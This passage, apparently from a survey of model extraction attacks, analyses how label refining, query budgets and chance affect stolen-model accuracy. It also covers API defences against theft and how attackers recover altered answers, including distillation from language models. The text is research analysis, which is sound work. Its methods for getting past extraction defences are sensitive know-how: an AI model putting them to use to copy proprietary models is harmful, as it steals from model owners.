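The gains reported so far range from a fraction of a point to more than thirty, but few of the experiments changed only the labels. To credit a gain to better labels, a researcher has to compare two attacks that differ in nothing else. Let $A_{\text{ref}}(B)$ be the average test accuracy of substitutes trained on refined labels with a budget of $B$ queries, and $A_{\text{raw}}(B)$ the average with the labels exactly as the API returned them. The gain is

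$$G(B) = A_{\text{ref}}(B) - A_{\text{raw}}(B)$$

Both attacks need the same pool of images, rule for choosing among them, architecture, starting weights, training time and regularisation, so that only the labels differ. In *SoK*, a review of attacks that exploit a model's explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) similarly define the value of an explanation as what the same attacker gains from it with everything else fixed. They note that many studies change the optimiser, the query strategy or the architecture as well as the explanation.

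When refining takes extra queries, the two attacks can't have both the same images and the same budget. Suppose each refined label takes $m$ queries, so the budget covers only $n = B/m$ images. Writing the number of images in brackets, the gain splits into two parts:

$$G(B) = \underbrace{\big[A_{\text{ref}}(n) - A_{\text{raw}}(n)\big]}_{\text{better labels, same images}} - \underbrace{\big[A_{\text{raw}}(B) - A_{\text{raw}}(n)\big]}_{\text{images the attacker gave up}}$$

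For example, if an attacker can make 10,000 queries and each refined label takes two, the attacker can label only 5,000 images. Suppose refining the labels on those images raises the stolen model's accuracy from 70% to 74%, but training on 10,000 images with raw labels would have given 76%. Refining then adds four points on the same images but leaves the stolen model two points less accurate than if the attacker had used every query for a raw label.

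The query budget also has to include every answer the attacker used, so Oliynyk and colleagues recommend counting any validation images that the victim labelled. They also distinguish the budget, which is a limit set from outside, from the number of queries an attack needs before it stops improving. The choice of budget matters because gains from refining usually shrink as queries increase. Most of the experiments they reviewed used fewer than 50,000 queries, with 10,000 to 50,000 especially common. In a survey of practitioners they cite, most deployed models accepted no outside queries. Unlimited access was the second most common answer, and some models allowed fewer than 1,000 queries or even fewer than 100.

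### More accuracy or fewer queries

A researcher can report the same gain as extra accuracy for a given number of queries or as fewer queries for a given accuracy, and the two can sound very different. In this invented example, refining adds one point of accuracy at every number of queries. The fourth column gives the number of raw labels needed to match the accuracy of the refined ones, found by linear interpolation.

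| Queries | Raw labels | Refined labels | Raw labels needed to match | Queries saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 51% | 1,083 | 8% |
| 2,000 | 62% | 63% | 2,222 | 10% |
| 4,000 | 71% | 72% | 4,667 | 14% |
| 8,000 | 77% | 78% | 10,667 | 25% |
| 16,000 | 80% | 81% | 32,000 | 50% |

For a small gain, the number of queries saved is roughly the gain divided by the slope of the curve, $G / A_{\text{raw}}'(B)$, so a given gain saves more queries as the curve flattens. At 16,000 queries, "half the queries" and "one point of accuracy" both describe the gain correctly, but the saving in queries is much more sensitive to error in the measured gain. If the true gain there were zero, the saving would be zero, and if it were two points, even 32,000 raw labels would not match it.

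In real attacks too, a similar gain in agreement can be worth many more queries at a large budget than at a small one. In *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2023) copied commercial APIs that recognise facial expressions, and measured agreement at several budgets with and without MixMatch. Against Microsoft's API, MixMatch raised agreement from 68.94% to 70.25% with 256 queries and from 81.42% to 82.47% with 4,096. Interpolation between their results suggests that achieving the same gains without MixMatch would have taken about 70 extra queries at the small budget and about 2,300 at the large one.

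A fair comparison of query savings also has to measure every attack at the same level of agreement. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on models that classify graph data, instead reports the budget at which each attack reaches 90% of its own best agreement. An attack that levels off early at 60% agreement only has to reach 54%, so it can look more efficient than one that climbs slowly to 90%.

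### What else changes the accuracy

Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks into 24 combinations of data, outputs and architecture, and consider two attacks comparable only if they fall into the same one. Attacks in the same combination can still differ in ways that matter, because the classification leaves out the substitute's starting weights. Of the 47 papers they reviewed, 29 don't report these weights. Nine trained the substitute from scratch, seven started from a pre-trained model, and two tried both.

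Liang and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. They copied APIs that classify the sentiment of a text, as well as the facial-expression APIs. In *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024) presented the E³ attack, which served as a baseline for StolenLoRA, and tested several changes to ordinary training.

| What changed | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights, random or pre-trained | Liang and colleagues, XLNet copying Amazon's text API | agreement 36.4% or 84.5% |
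| Optimiser, SGD or AdamW | Liang and colleagues, ResNet-50 copying Amazon's face API | agreement 56.1% or 64.2% |
| Altered copies of the training images | Liang and colleagues, 11 pairs of API and dataset | from −1.2 to +4.1 points of agreement |
| Size of the ResNet | Liang and colleagues, Amazon's face API | under 0.6 points of agreement |
| Choosing ImageNet classes by the similarity of their names to the victim's | Zhu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | +0.37 points of accuracy over random choice |

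Pre-training made a 48-point difference for the language model but only a marginal one for the image networks, and network size hardly mattered. The optimisers used settings from earlier work, so tuning might have helped SGD catch up. Several of these effects are larger than the one to three points that StolenLoRA gained from refining labels. If only one of two attacks used a pre-trained substitute, comparing their accuracy would therefore show almost nothing about the effect of labels.

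The choice of images has a similar effect. Shafran and colleagues point out that attacks usually differ simultaneously in how much data similar to the victim's they use, what unrelated data they add and how they choose queries, so it is hard to tell why one works better. In their CIFAR-10 tests, adding unrelated images improved accuracy by up to 50% for an attacker who held 1% of the victim's training images, but by no more than 1.4% for one who held half.

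The gain from MixMatch varied widely between settings. With about 250 queries, it raised agreement by 35 points in the CIFAR-10 attack by Jagielski and colleagues, but by only 1.3 points against Microsoft's API. The difference may be because the CIFAR-10 attacker held the victim's own training images. This is more likely than Liang and colleagues' suggestion that the CIFAR-10 victim was simpler. They describe it as a one-layer network, but it was a WideResNet-28-2, a deep convolutional network.

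Weak baselines can also make a gain look larger. Truong and colleagues reported that their data-free attack reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the same attack reached 81.13% when the MEGEX researchers ran it, and MEGEX reached 91.61% with the same number of queries. MEGEX's gain is therefore 10.5 points over the rerun but 3.5 over the published result. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same baseline against a victim model with 94.97% accuracy, it reached 40.61%.

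Zhu and colleagues' own attack is easier to interpret because they report an intermediate version. They trained the substitutes on the victim's probabilities for 50,000 images of the same kind as the victim's training data, and they made two changes. First, they applied a temperature of 100 to both models' outputs. They present this as new to model stealing, though Jagielski and colleagues had already rescaled a victim's probabilities in 2019. Second, they trained mostly on random crops shrunk from 32 to 24 pixels a side, then finished at full size.

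| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Victim with 94.97% accuracy | Victim with 95.94% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | 91.56% ± 0.38 | 91.28% ± 0.86 |
| With temperature | 94.11% ± 0.20 | 94.48% ± 0.37 |
| With temperature and smaller images | 95.48% ± 0.25 | 95.62% ± 0.14 |

The temperature added about three points, and the smaller images added another 1.1 to 1.4, roughly what self-distillation added in *Black-Box Dissector*. Without the middle row, a reader might have credited all four points to the temperature. The effect of the smaller images also varied. Against one CIFAR-100 victim, they added 2.4 points when the queries resembled the victim's data but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points when the queries were ImageNet photographs.

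Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) provide a good model for a fair test in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*. They trained pairs of students with the same architecture and hyperparameters, one on a teacher's probabilities and the other on true labels, and repeated each run with five random seeds. They also trained students with label smoothing to check whether softening the labels in any way would produce the same gain. On CIFAR-100, soft labels added 25.5 points with a tenth of the images and 2.1 points with all of them, while label smoothing added at most 0.6 points. A comparable test of label refining would replace the true labels with the victim's class names.

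In their results, the size of an accuracy gain is also a poor guide to how many queries it saves. On CIFAR-100, the 25.5-point gain brought accuracy to 60.8%, which would have taken about three times as many true labels. On CIFAR-10, a gain of only 3.3 points with 40% of the images was enough to match the accuracy from true labels for all of them, which is 2.5 times as many.

### The ceiling on agreement and the role of chance

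Two attacks that differ only in their labels can also get different results by chance. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, models trained on the same labelled data agreed only about 93.4% of the time. Fixing the starting weights and image order raised this to just 93.7%, because GPU arithmetic also varies slightly between runs. On images altered to fool the victim, agreement was 67.1% with nothing fixed and 73.6% with both fixed.

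This limits how much better labels can help in such an attack. If a substitute already agrees with the victim on 92% of test images and retraining gives 93.4%, at most 1.4 points remain to be gained, so a one-point improvement would be most of the possible gain. The limit depends on the task. The networks in that experiment were only about 90% accurate, and substitutes on easier tasks agree with their victims more often. A researcher can estimate the limit for another task by training the victim twice and measuring how often the two models agree.

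Two networks that disagree on 6.6% of test images can still be equally accurate, because their errors may balance out. On 10,000 test images, they would disagree on 660. If exactly one network were right on each of these, and a coin toss decided which, the difference in their number of correct predictions would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{660} \approx 26$, or 0.26 percentage points of accuracy. At the same rate of disagreement on 122 images, the apparent size of the gallbladder test set in the medical experiments, the standard deviation would be about 2.3 points.

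Real runs can vary more than this, because a poor run may go wrong on many images at once. Knockoff Nets varied by 0.86 points against one of the CIFAR-10 victims above, even with 50,000 queries. In the Microsoft experiment, the spread for MixMatch with 256 queries was 1.35 points, larger than its 1.31-point gain. With 4,096 queries, the spread was 0.35 points, a third of the gain. A single run is least reliable with a small query budget, which is also when refining should help most.

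If single runs have a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two averages of $k$ runs has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

With $s = 1$ point, the standard error of the difference is 1.41 points for single runs and 0.63 points for five runs of each attack. Two attacks that are equally accurate on average would then differ by at least one point in about half of single-run comparisons, and by at least two points in about one in six. With five runs each, a two-point gain would be more than three standard errors, which is hard to explain by chance.

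By this standard, none of StolenLoRA's four single-run gains from refining is reliable on its own. All four are positive, which would happen one time in sixteen if refining did nothing and the results were independent. That is some evidence that refining helped, but little evidence of how much.

Giving both attacks the same random seed appears to remove little of this noise, since it raised agreement only slightly on Fashion-MNIST. Repeated runs are more useful, and they should vary both the random draw of query images and the starting weights.

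Reporting the best of several settings tends to overstate accuracy, and repeating the best one afterwards doesn't reveal this bias. If five settings are equally good and each gets one run with $s = 1$, the best result will be on average 1.2 points above their true accuracy. The baseline should get the same number of tries. Choosing the best setting by its accuracy on correctly labelled test images also relies on information that a thief usually lacks.

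### When accuracy rises and agreement falls

On inputs that the victim classifies correctly, accuracy and agreement are the same thing. They differ only where the victim is wrong. If the victim's accuracy is $a$, and the substitute corrects a share $c$ of the victim's mistakes and copies a share $d$ of them exactly, then

$$\text{accuracy} - \text{agreement} = (1-a)(c-d)$$

Suppose that a victim is right on 900 of 1,000 test images, and that refining has the following effect:

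| | Raw labels | Refined labels |
|---|---|---|
| Victim right, substitute right | 800 | 805 |
| Victim wrong, substitute right | 20 | 45 |
| Victim wrong, substitute makes the same mistake | 50 | 30 |
| Victim wrong, substitute makes another mistake | 30 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 82.0% | 85.0% |
| Agreement | 85.0% | 83.5% |

Refining the labels raised the substitute's accuracy by three points but lowered its agreement with the victim by 1.5 points, mainly because it stopped the substitute from learning some of the victim's mistakes. Zhu and colleagues' substitute was even more accurate than its victim (95.48% versus 94.97%), whereas a perfect copy would have had the same accuracy as the victim.

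Whether agreement with the victim and accuracy rise together depends partly on how good the victim is. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled a CIFAR-100 network into another of the same design. As they added synthetic images to the transfer set, the student agreed with its teacher more often but became less accurate, because it lost the advantage it had gained by differing from the teacher. With a better teacher, an ensemble of three networks, agreement and accuracy both rose. An attacker whose victim is much better than any model they could train themselves can therefore expect closer imitation to improve accuracy too.

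Higher agreement doesn't prove that the substitute has learned anything specific to its victim, because agreement can rise with accuracy alone. Stanton and colleagues point out that a model with 95% accuracy agrees with an unrelated model of 75% accuracy on at least 70% of inputs, but with one of 55% accuracy on at most 60%. They propose a control that also suits tests of label refining. The researcher independently trains a second victim, steals it in the same way, and measures how often the second substitute agrees with the first victim. If it agrees as often as the first substitute does, the labels taught the task rather than anything specific to the first victim.

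Accuracy is the more suitable measure when the attacker wants a working model (theft), and agreement with the victim's predictions is more suitable when the attacker wants to use the copy to study the victim (reconnaissance), for example to find out whether a particular record was in its training data. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting both, along with the victim's accuracy, because no single measure appears in all the papers they reviewed and the papers often omit agreement.

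A substitute that agrees with the victim more often on ordinary test images may agree less often on adversarial examples, which matters to an attacker who plans to craft them. With 2,048 queries to Amazon's face API, MixMatch raised agreement on ordinary images from 59.66% to 62.32% but lowered it on adversarial examples from 18.59% to 15.70%. Liang and colleagues suggest that blending images, as MixMatch does, smooths the substitute's decision boundary, so it misses the sharp bends in the victim's.

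## Refining labels that the defender has altered

An API operator can defend against theft by altering the victim model's answers before returning them. The operator usually can't tell thieves from honest customers, so most of these defences alter everyone's answers to some degree and have to leave the service usable. Label refining could undermine these defences because a method that corrects accidental label errors may also correct deliberate ones.

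### What the defender changes

The simplest defence returns only the top class. Honest users still get the same class but lose the confidence scores, which some of them need to recognise inputs that the model wasn't built for. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) measures this loss with a score that is 1 when the confidence values separate familiar from unfamiliar images perfectly and 0.5 when they are no better than guessing, so a defence that returns only the class always scores 0.5.

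Adaptive misinformation, a defence by Kariyappa and Qureshi, mainly alters the answers to unfamiliar inputs. The defender trains a second network to avoid the correct class and mixes its output $f'(x)$ with the victim's output $f(x)$:

$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f'(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\nu(\max_k f(x)_k - \tau)}}$$

Here $\tau$ is a confidence threshold and $\nu$ sets how abruptly the mixture changes around that threshold. With $\tau = 0.7$ and $\nu = 20$, the misleading network supplies 0.7% of the answer when the victim's confidence is 0.95, and 99.8% when the confidence is 0.4. A thief who sends unrelated photographs gets mostly misleading answers, but an honest customer who sends a blurred picture does too.

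Prediction poisoning, from the researchers who introduced Knockoff Nets, tries to misdirect the substitute's training. For each query, the defender searches for altered probabilities $\tilde y$ that turn the gradient as far as possible from the direction that the true probabilities $y$ would give:

$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \left\| \frac{G^\top \tilde y}{\|G^\top \tilde y\|} - \frac{G^\top y}{\|G^\top y\|} \right\|^2$$

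The matrix $G$ contains one gradient per class, computed on a stand-in for the thief's model. A limit on the size of the change partly protects honest users. If the changes to all the probabilities can add up to at most 0.5, the defender can turn (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into (0.35, 0.55, 0.1), which has a different top class, but can't change the top class of (0.95, 0.04, 0.01). Honest users still get unreliable probabilities and, on uncertain pictures, sometimes the wrong class. They also wait longer, because the search takes a lot of computation.

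In 2024, Wu, Fu and colleagues, in *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix*, replaced the search with one matrix multiplication. Each entry of the matrix gives the share of one class's probability that the defender moves to another class. For cat, dog and truck, it might be

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.5 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

This turns the cat photograph's probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 into 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14. Cat is still the top class, but only by 0.04. A less certain prediction of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 becomes 0.325, 0.395 and 0.28, which changes the API's top class from cat to dog. Wu and colleagues chose the matrix by simulating a theft. They adjusted the entries to make the simulated copy inaccurate while keeping the victim's top class the same as often as possible.

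The remaining defence comes from *StolenLoRA*, whose victims consist of a public model and a small set of add-on weights. Wang and colleagues trained two sets, $A$ and $B$, with the loss

$$L(A) + L(B) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,B)$$

The first two terms keep both versions accurate, and the last rewards differences between their probabilities. The API picks one of the two versions at random for each query, so an honest user who sends the same picture twice may get different answers.

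### Why refining should help the thief

Wu and colleagues proved that, with enough queries, training on answers altered by their matrix amounts to training on noisy labels, with a different weight for each example. They say this is why the defence works, since neural networks tend to memorise wrong labels and then do worse on new images. But self-distillation and moving-average labels both helped most when many labels were wrong, which suggests that a thief's substitute trained with them should tolerate the defence better than one that fits every answer exactly.

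This argument holds for random errors, which averaging over similar pictures can correct. The matrix in the example changes the answers for all confidently labelled cat pictures in nearly the same way, so averaging them gives another altered answer. Cat still leads, but by 0.04 instead of 0.75, and a small error in the substitute is enough to put dog first.

### Self-distillation under two defences

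*Black-Box Dissector* provides the most direct test because it reports results with and without self-distillation under two of the defences. The victim was the CIFAR-10 classifier from the earlier experiments. A higher setting means a stronger defence.

| Defence and setting | Victim | Knockoff Nets | Dissector without self-distillation | Full Dissector | Gain from self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
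| None | 91.56% | 74.44% | 79.02% | 80.47% | 1.45 |
| Adaptive misinformation, 0.5 | 91.23% | 74.13% | 78.66% | 79.95% | 1.29 |
| Adaptive misinformation, 0.7 | 89.10% | 73.61% | 73.61% | 78.25% | 4.64 |
| Adaptive misinformation, 0.9 | 85.14% | 54.98% | 61.81% | 74.40% | 12.59 |
| Prediction poisoning, 0.5 | 91.56% | 71.83% | 78.87% | 80.01% | 1.14 |
| Prediction poisoning, 0.8 | 89.45% | 58.01% | 76.49% | 79.23% | 2.74 |

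Self-distillation added little to the stolen model's accuracy against the mild settings but added 12.59 points against the strongest adaptive misinformation, as one would expect if it repairs wrong labels. At that strongest setting, the defence lowered the victim model's accuracy by 6.42 points, which gave honest users about three quarters more errors. It lowered the accuracy of the model stolen with the full attack by slightly less, 6.07 points.

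Self-distillation explains much less of Dissector's resistance to prediction poisoning. At the stronger setting, Knockoff Nets lost 16 points, while Dissector lost only 2.5 even without self-distillation. The rest of its resistance must come from another part of the attack, perhaps the extra answers about partly covered images. The type of label may also matter, because the victims in *Black-Box Dissector* return only class names. If they also did so in this test, poisoning could affect the thief only where it changed the top class.

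The paper attributes the benefit of self-distillation to less overfitting on noisy labels. That is plausible, but self-distillation also adds images that the attacker never sent to the victim, and the defence can alter their pseudo-labels only indirectly, through the substitute. Without a defence, doubling the weight decay recovered most of the accuracy lost by removing self-distillation, but this was not tested under the defences. A gain of 12.59 points is too large to dismiss as chance, even though the results cover one dataset and the paper gives no spread for them.

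### Random answers from two models

Wang and colleagues tested their two-model defence on the bird classifier (CUBS200) with 10,000 queries. The table gives the substitute's accuracy before and after the defence. The defended accuracy for the two StolenLoRA attacks is the undefended result minus the reported drop in accuracy.

| Attack | Same backbone | Loss in points | Different backbone | Loss in points |
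|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | 70.90% → 20.78% | 50.12 | 6.77% → 1.21% | 5.56 |
| StolenLoRA, random querying | 75.35% → 52.40% | 22.95 | 45.70% → 30.07% | 15.63 |
| StolenLoRA, full strategy with refining | 73.23% → 63.60% | 9.63 | 50.14% → 35.80% | 14.34 |

With the same backbone, the full strategy started out slightly less accurate than random querying but lost less than half as much accuracy, so it ended up clearly more accurate. Across backbones, the two attacks lost about the same amount of accuracy.

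Wang and colleagues credit both the choice of queries and label refining for the smaller loss of accuracy, but they measured refining separately only without the defence. The full strategy also trains on synthetic pictures whose labels come from the prompts, and the defence cannot alter those labels. These labels alone could explain the smaller loss. They might also explain the difference between the two settings, since a substitute with the victim's backbone is more accurate and so probably accepts more prompt labels without querying the victim. Running the full strategy under the defence without refining would show how much refining contributed.

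The large loss for Knockoff Nets suggests that the images matter at least as much as how the labels are treated. Knockoff Nets uses everyday photographs that are unlike the victim's bird pictures, and two models trained to be accurate on birds can differ more in their predictions on other images.

### Noise that resists repair

A defender can also choose alterations that are hard to average away. Wu and colleagues measured the stolen model's accuracy when the defender accepted a loss of 1, 2 or 5 points in the victim model's accuracy.

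| Victim's task | Thief's images | No defence | Victim loses 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.17% | 61.79% | 52.91% | 42.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | matching ImageNet classes | 91.78% | 84.10% | 80.60% | 77.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 51.95% | 28.01% | 18.34% | 13.37% |
| CIFAR-100 | matching ImageNet classes | 66.82% | 56.73% | 49.18% | 31.48% |
| CUBS200 | Caltech256 | 48.93% | 19.10% | 15.79% | 13.11% |
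| CUBS200 | matching ImageNet classes | 62.12% | 36.35% | 33.10% | 26.33% |

On CIFAR-10, a defense that lowered the victim's accuracy by one point lowered the stolen model's accuracy by 23 points when the thief used unrelated images, but by less than 8 when the thief used suitable ones. The victim's predictions have higher confidence on images of its own classes, so the defender's matrix changes the top class less often.

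The structure of the noise mattered more than its amount. Wu and colleagues compared the optimised matrix with one that moved just as much probability but spread it evenly over the other classes. On CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 images as queries, the stolen model reached 71.43% accuracy against the even matrix and 32.41% against the optimised one. The victim's accuracy was about one percentage point lower with the optimised matrix. Label refining repairs evenly spread errors most easily, so its success on random labels is weak evidence of how well it would work against optimised noise.

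The theory in *Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) also suggests that effective alterations have to depend on the query and suit the particular attack. The defender therefore has to guess how the thief will train. Wu and colleagues assumed that the thief trains on the answers as received, and their main experiments include no method for learning from noisy labels.

That omission is important because the idea of a noise transition matrix comes from research on such methods, which estimate the matrix in order to correct for it. If a fixed matrix has an inverse, a thief who knew the matrix could in principle recover the original probabilities from the altered ones. Wu and colleagues also tried a version that reduces the victim's prediction to its top class before applying the matrix. Undoing the matrix would then reveal only that class. The thief's accuracy was similar under both versions.

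### How much a thief can recover

Tang and colleagues assumed a much stronger attacker, who knows exactly how the defence works and tries to infer the original probabilities before training. They derived a limit on how well any such attempt can do. Suppose that the attacker receives $N$ answers over $C$ classes. Let $Y$ be the original probabilities, $\hat Y$ the altered ones and $\tilde Y$ the attacker's reconstruction. Then

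$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde Y - Y\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{NC}{2\pi e}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2}{NC}\,h(Y \mid \hat Y)\right)$$

where $h(Y \mid \hat Y)$ is the conditional entropy, a measure of how uncertain the original answers remain once the attacker has seen the altered ones. If the defender's change is reversible, nothing remains uncertain and the limit is zero, however distorted the answers look.

Their defence therefore returns the same probabilities for many different predictions. The first prediction for each top class becomes a representative. A later prediction with the same top class is replaced by that representative if the two are close enough, and otherwise becomes the representative of a new group. Suppose that three cat pictures have the (cat, dog, truck) probabilities (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), (0.60, 0.10, 0.30) and (0.65, 0.15, 0.20), and that the API returns the first vector for all three.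 An attacker who knows this can do no better on average than guess the mean, (0.65, 0.17, 0.18), for each picture. They can't tell which pictures looked more like a dog and which looked more like a truck.

Honest users always get the original top class, and the defender sets how much the other values can change. With a total change of up to 0.75, the confidence values still separated familiar from unfamiliar images with a score of at least 0.8. The method adds very little to the response time.

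The table shows a thief's results with up to 50,000 queries, first from training on natural photographs with the answers as received, and then from the best attack that Tang and colleagues tried.

| Defence | CUBS200, answers as received | CUBS200, best attack | CIFAR-10, answers as received | CIFAR-10, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.28% | 71.28% | 87.32% | 87.86% |
| Prediction poisoning | 49.90% | 71.16% | 83.61% | 87.20% |
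| Adaptive misinformation | 52.09% | 71.61% | 82.84% | 87.13% |
| Rounding to one decimal | 63.27% | 66.33% | 86.91% | 87.37% |
| Top class only | 49.10% | 53.33% | 83.51% | 86.16% |
| Grouped answers | 52.97% | 55.56% | 84.11% | 85.36% |

On CUBS200, prediction poisoning and adaptive misinformation each lowered the accuracy of a naive attacker's stolen model by about 20 points, but neither lowered the accuracy of the best-informed attacker's model. Defences that discard information were much more effective against the best-informed attacker.

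However, to save computation, Tang and colleagues let the strongest attack search for the original probabilities only near the true ones, which is help that a real thief would not have. An earlier recovery method, which trains a network to guess the original answers, did less well, so knowing that a defence exists is not always enough to undo it. On CUBS200, this method raised the stolen model's accuracy from 49.90% to 60.94% against prediction poisoning but lowered it from 52.09% to 39.09% against adaptive misinformation.

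The best attack on the defence that returns only the top class refined the labels by averaging the victim's answers over several altered copies of each image, which gives a rough soft label. This added 4 points on CUBS200 and nearly 6 on CIFAR-100, but it took several queries per image, and the comparison doesn't account for the extra queries. The rotation loss from the earlier ImageNet attack can help when labels are scarce, but here it lowered accuracy in 30 of the 32 combinations of defence and dataset.

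Refining could also still help despite the limit on recovery, because the limit applies to the uncertainty that remains given everything the attacker knows, including the images. Once a substitute has learned from thousands of answers which birds look alike, less uncertainty remains about any one answer. None of the attacks in the comparison updated its labels from the substitute's predictions, so it is unclear how much of the missing information an attack that did so would recover.

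The limit also does not prevent theft, because it restricts only how well an attacker can reconstruct probabilities, and the API still returns the correct top class. On CIFAR-10, grouping the answers lowered the best stolen model's accuracy by only 2.5 points, because with ten classes an attacker needs little more than the class name.

Later work treats label recovery as a standard threat. *QUEEN* (2024) calls it the greatest danger to its own defence and includes it in the experiments, and *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tests defences for language models against attackers who rewrite the protected answers. However, *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026), which studies models that recommend decisions, proves a lower limit on the attacker's error but leaves attackers who model the defence to future work.

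### Monitoring and watermarks

If the operator can identify the thief's account, it can leave the answers to honest users unchanged. *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares each account's last 64 to 256 queries with the victim's training images, class by class, using the victim's internal features. If the difference is too large, the API returns random classes to that account. With ten classes, about one in ten of these labels is correct and no class is more likely than another, so the labels contain no information that refining could recover.

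In their tests, adaptive misinformation reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model stolen with Knockoff Nets from 87.11% to 77.2%, while this defence reduced it to 10.29%, about the level of guessing. The defence lowered the victim's accuracy by at most 0.09 points on any task. It assumes that honest users' queries resemble the training data more than a thief's do. When honest users of a digit classifier sent digits from another collection, a threshold that accepted 95% of their batches also accepted 8% to 14% of the malicious ones.

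Mei and colleagues also tested a thief who hides unrelated images among suitable ones. When 5,000 real CIFAR-10 images made up a tenth of the queries, the substitute reached only 25.88%. A thief who used those 5,000 images alone reached 70.77%, so adding the unrelated images made the attack worse. Monitoring stops working when a thief sends only suitable images, because it then has little to detect. With just 250 answers to such images and a large pool of similar unlabeled ones, MixMatch reached 87.98%. Thieves can also divide their queries among several accounts, as Tang and colleagues point out.

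Watermarks help a model's owner prove theft but don't prevent it. The owner trains the victim to give unusual answers to a secret set of inputs and later checks whether a suspect model gives the same answers. Ordinary watermarks often disappear when a thief trains a copy. *T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore simulates a theft while training the victim and adjusts the victim's weights until the simulated copy inherits the watermark. The simulated thief imitates the victim's probabilities directly, so a real thief who refines the labels carries out a different attack from the simulated one. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) offers a watermark that an operator can add to an existing service.

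A watermark is useful only if the owner finds the copy and can query it. It offers no protection against a thief who keeps the copy private, for instance to prepare adversarial examples against the original model.

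## When the label is a language model's answer

An attacker who steals from a language model trains their own model on text that the target model writes. Researchers usually call this distillation, whether or not the target model's owner allows it. Most of what applies to a classifier's labels also applies to this text, but a language model's answer is partly random and can run to hundreds of words, including the reasoning behind the final answer.

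### A sampled word is a random draw

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, as Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. The provider's software normally draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

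Suppose that a victim has written "The animal in the garden was a" and gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, "dog" 0.3 and "fox" 0.1. In ten draws, it might produce "cat" seven times, "dog" twice and "fox" once. An attacker could receive any of these labels:

| What the API returns | cat | dog | fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Most likely token, however often the attacker asks | 1 | 0 | 0 |
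| One sampled token, here "dog" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of ten sampled tokens | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The next-token probabilities correspond to a classifier's soft label. A sampled token is not quite equivalent to a hard label, because it can change when the attacker repeats the query, and each repeat reveals more about the probabilities. After $k$ draws, the estimated probability of "cat" has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / k}$, which is 0.15 for ten draws and 0.05 for a hundred. The variance argument of Menon and colleagues therefore applies to sampled text, though not to a classifier's rounded answers. If the API lets the user lower the sampling temperature, a sampled token behaves more like a hard label. At a temperature of 0.5 the three probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and close to zero the answer is almost always "cat".

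The usual way to train on a text $y_1, \dots, y_N$, written in answer to a prompt $x$, is to minimise

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log g_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

which is the cross-entropy with one drawn label per token. Over many sampled texts, this loss has the same minimum as training on the probabilities themselves. One query can thus provide hundreds of labels, though they all belong to a single path through the possible answers. Once the model has drawn "dog", the rest of the text is about a dog.

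Exact agreement is of little use for comparing long answers. If every token in a 200-token text had a probability of 0.9, the victim would produce that exact text about seven times in ten billion attempts. Researchers instead compare final answers or score how similar two texts are.

There is little evidence that token probabilities help an attacker much. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, trained Llama3-8B, a small open model, on GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to 64 questions from PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Training on the text alone gave 76.0% accuracy, and adding the token probabilities gave 75.9%. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the probabilities raised accuracy from 38.1% to 46.3%, but that result is hard to trust because GPT-3.5-turbo itself scored only 41.4% and the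 text-only runs varied by 17 points. The reported precision is also exactly 0.500 for every model, and the recall is half the accuracy, as would happen if the correct option had the same label in every question, in which case a model could improve just by favouring that label.

### What a worked solution adds

Ma and colleagues define a reasoning trace as a series of intermediate steps followed by a final answer. Suppose the question is how much 12 pens cost at $2 for three. A substitute trained only on the answer "8" doesn't learn which calculation produced it, since 12 − 4 is also 8. A trace that divides 12 by 3 and multiplies the result by 2 also shows the method, which works for other numbers of pens. A classifier's output doesn't show how the network arrived at it, even when the output is a full probability vector.

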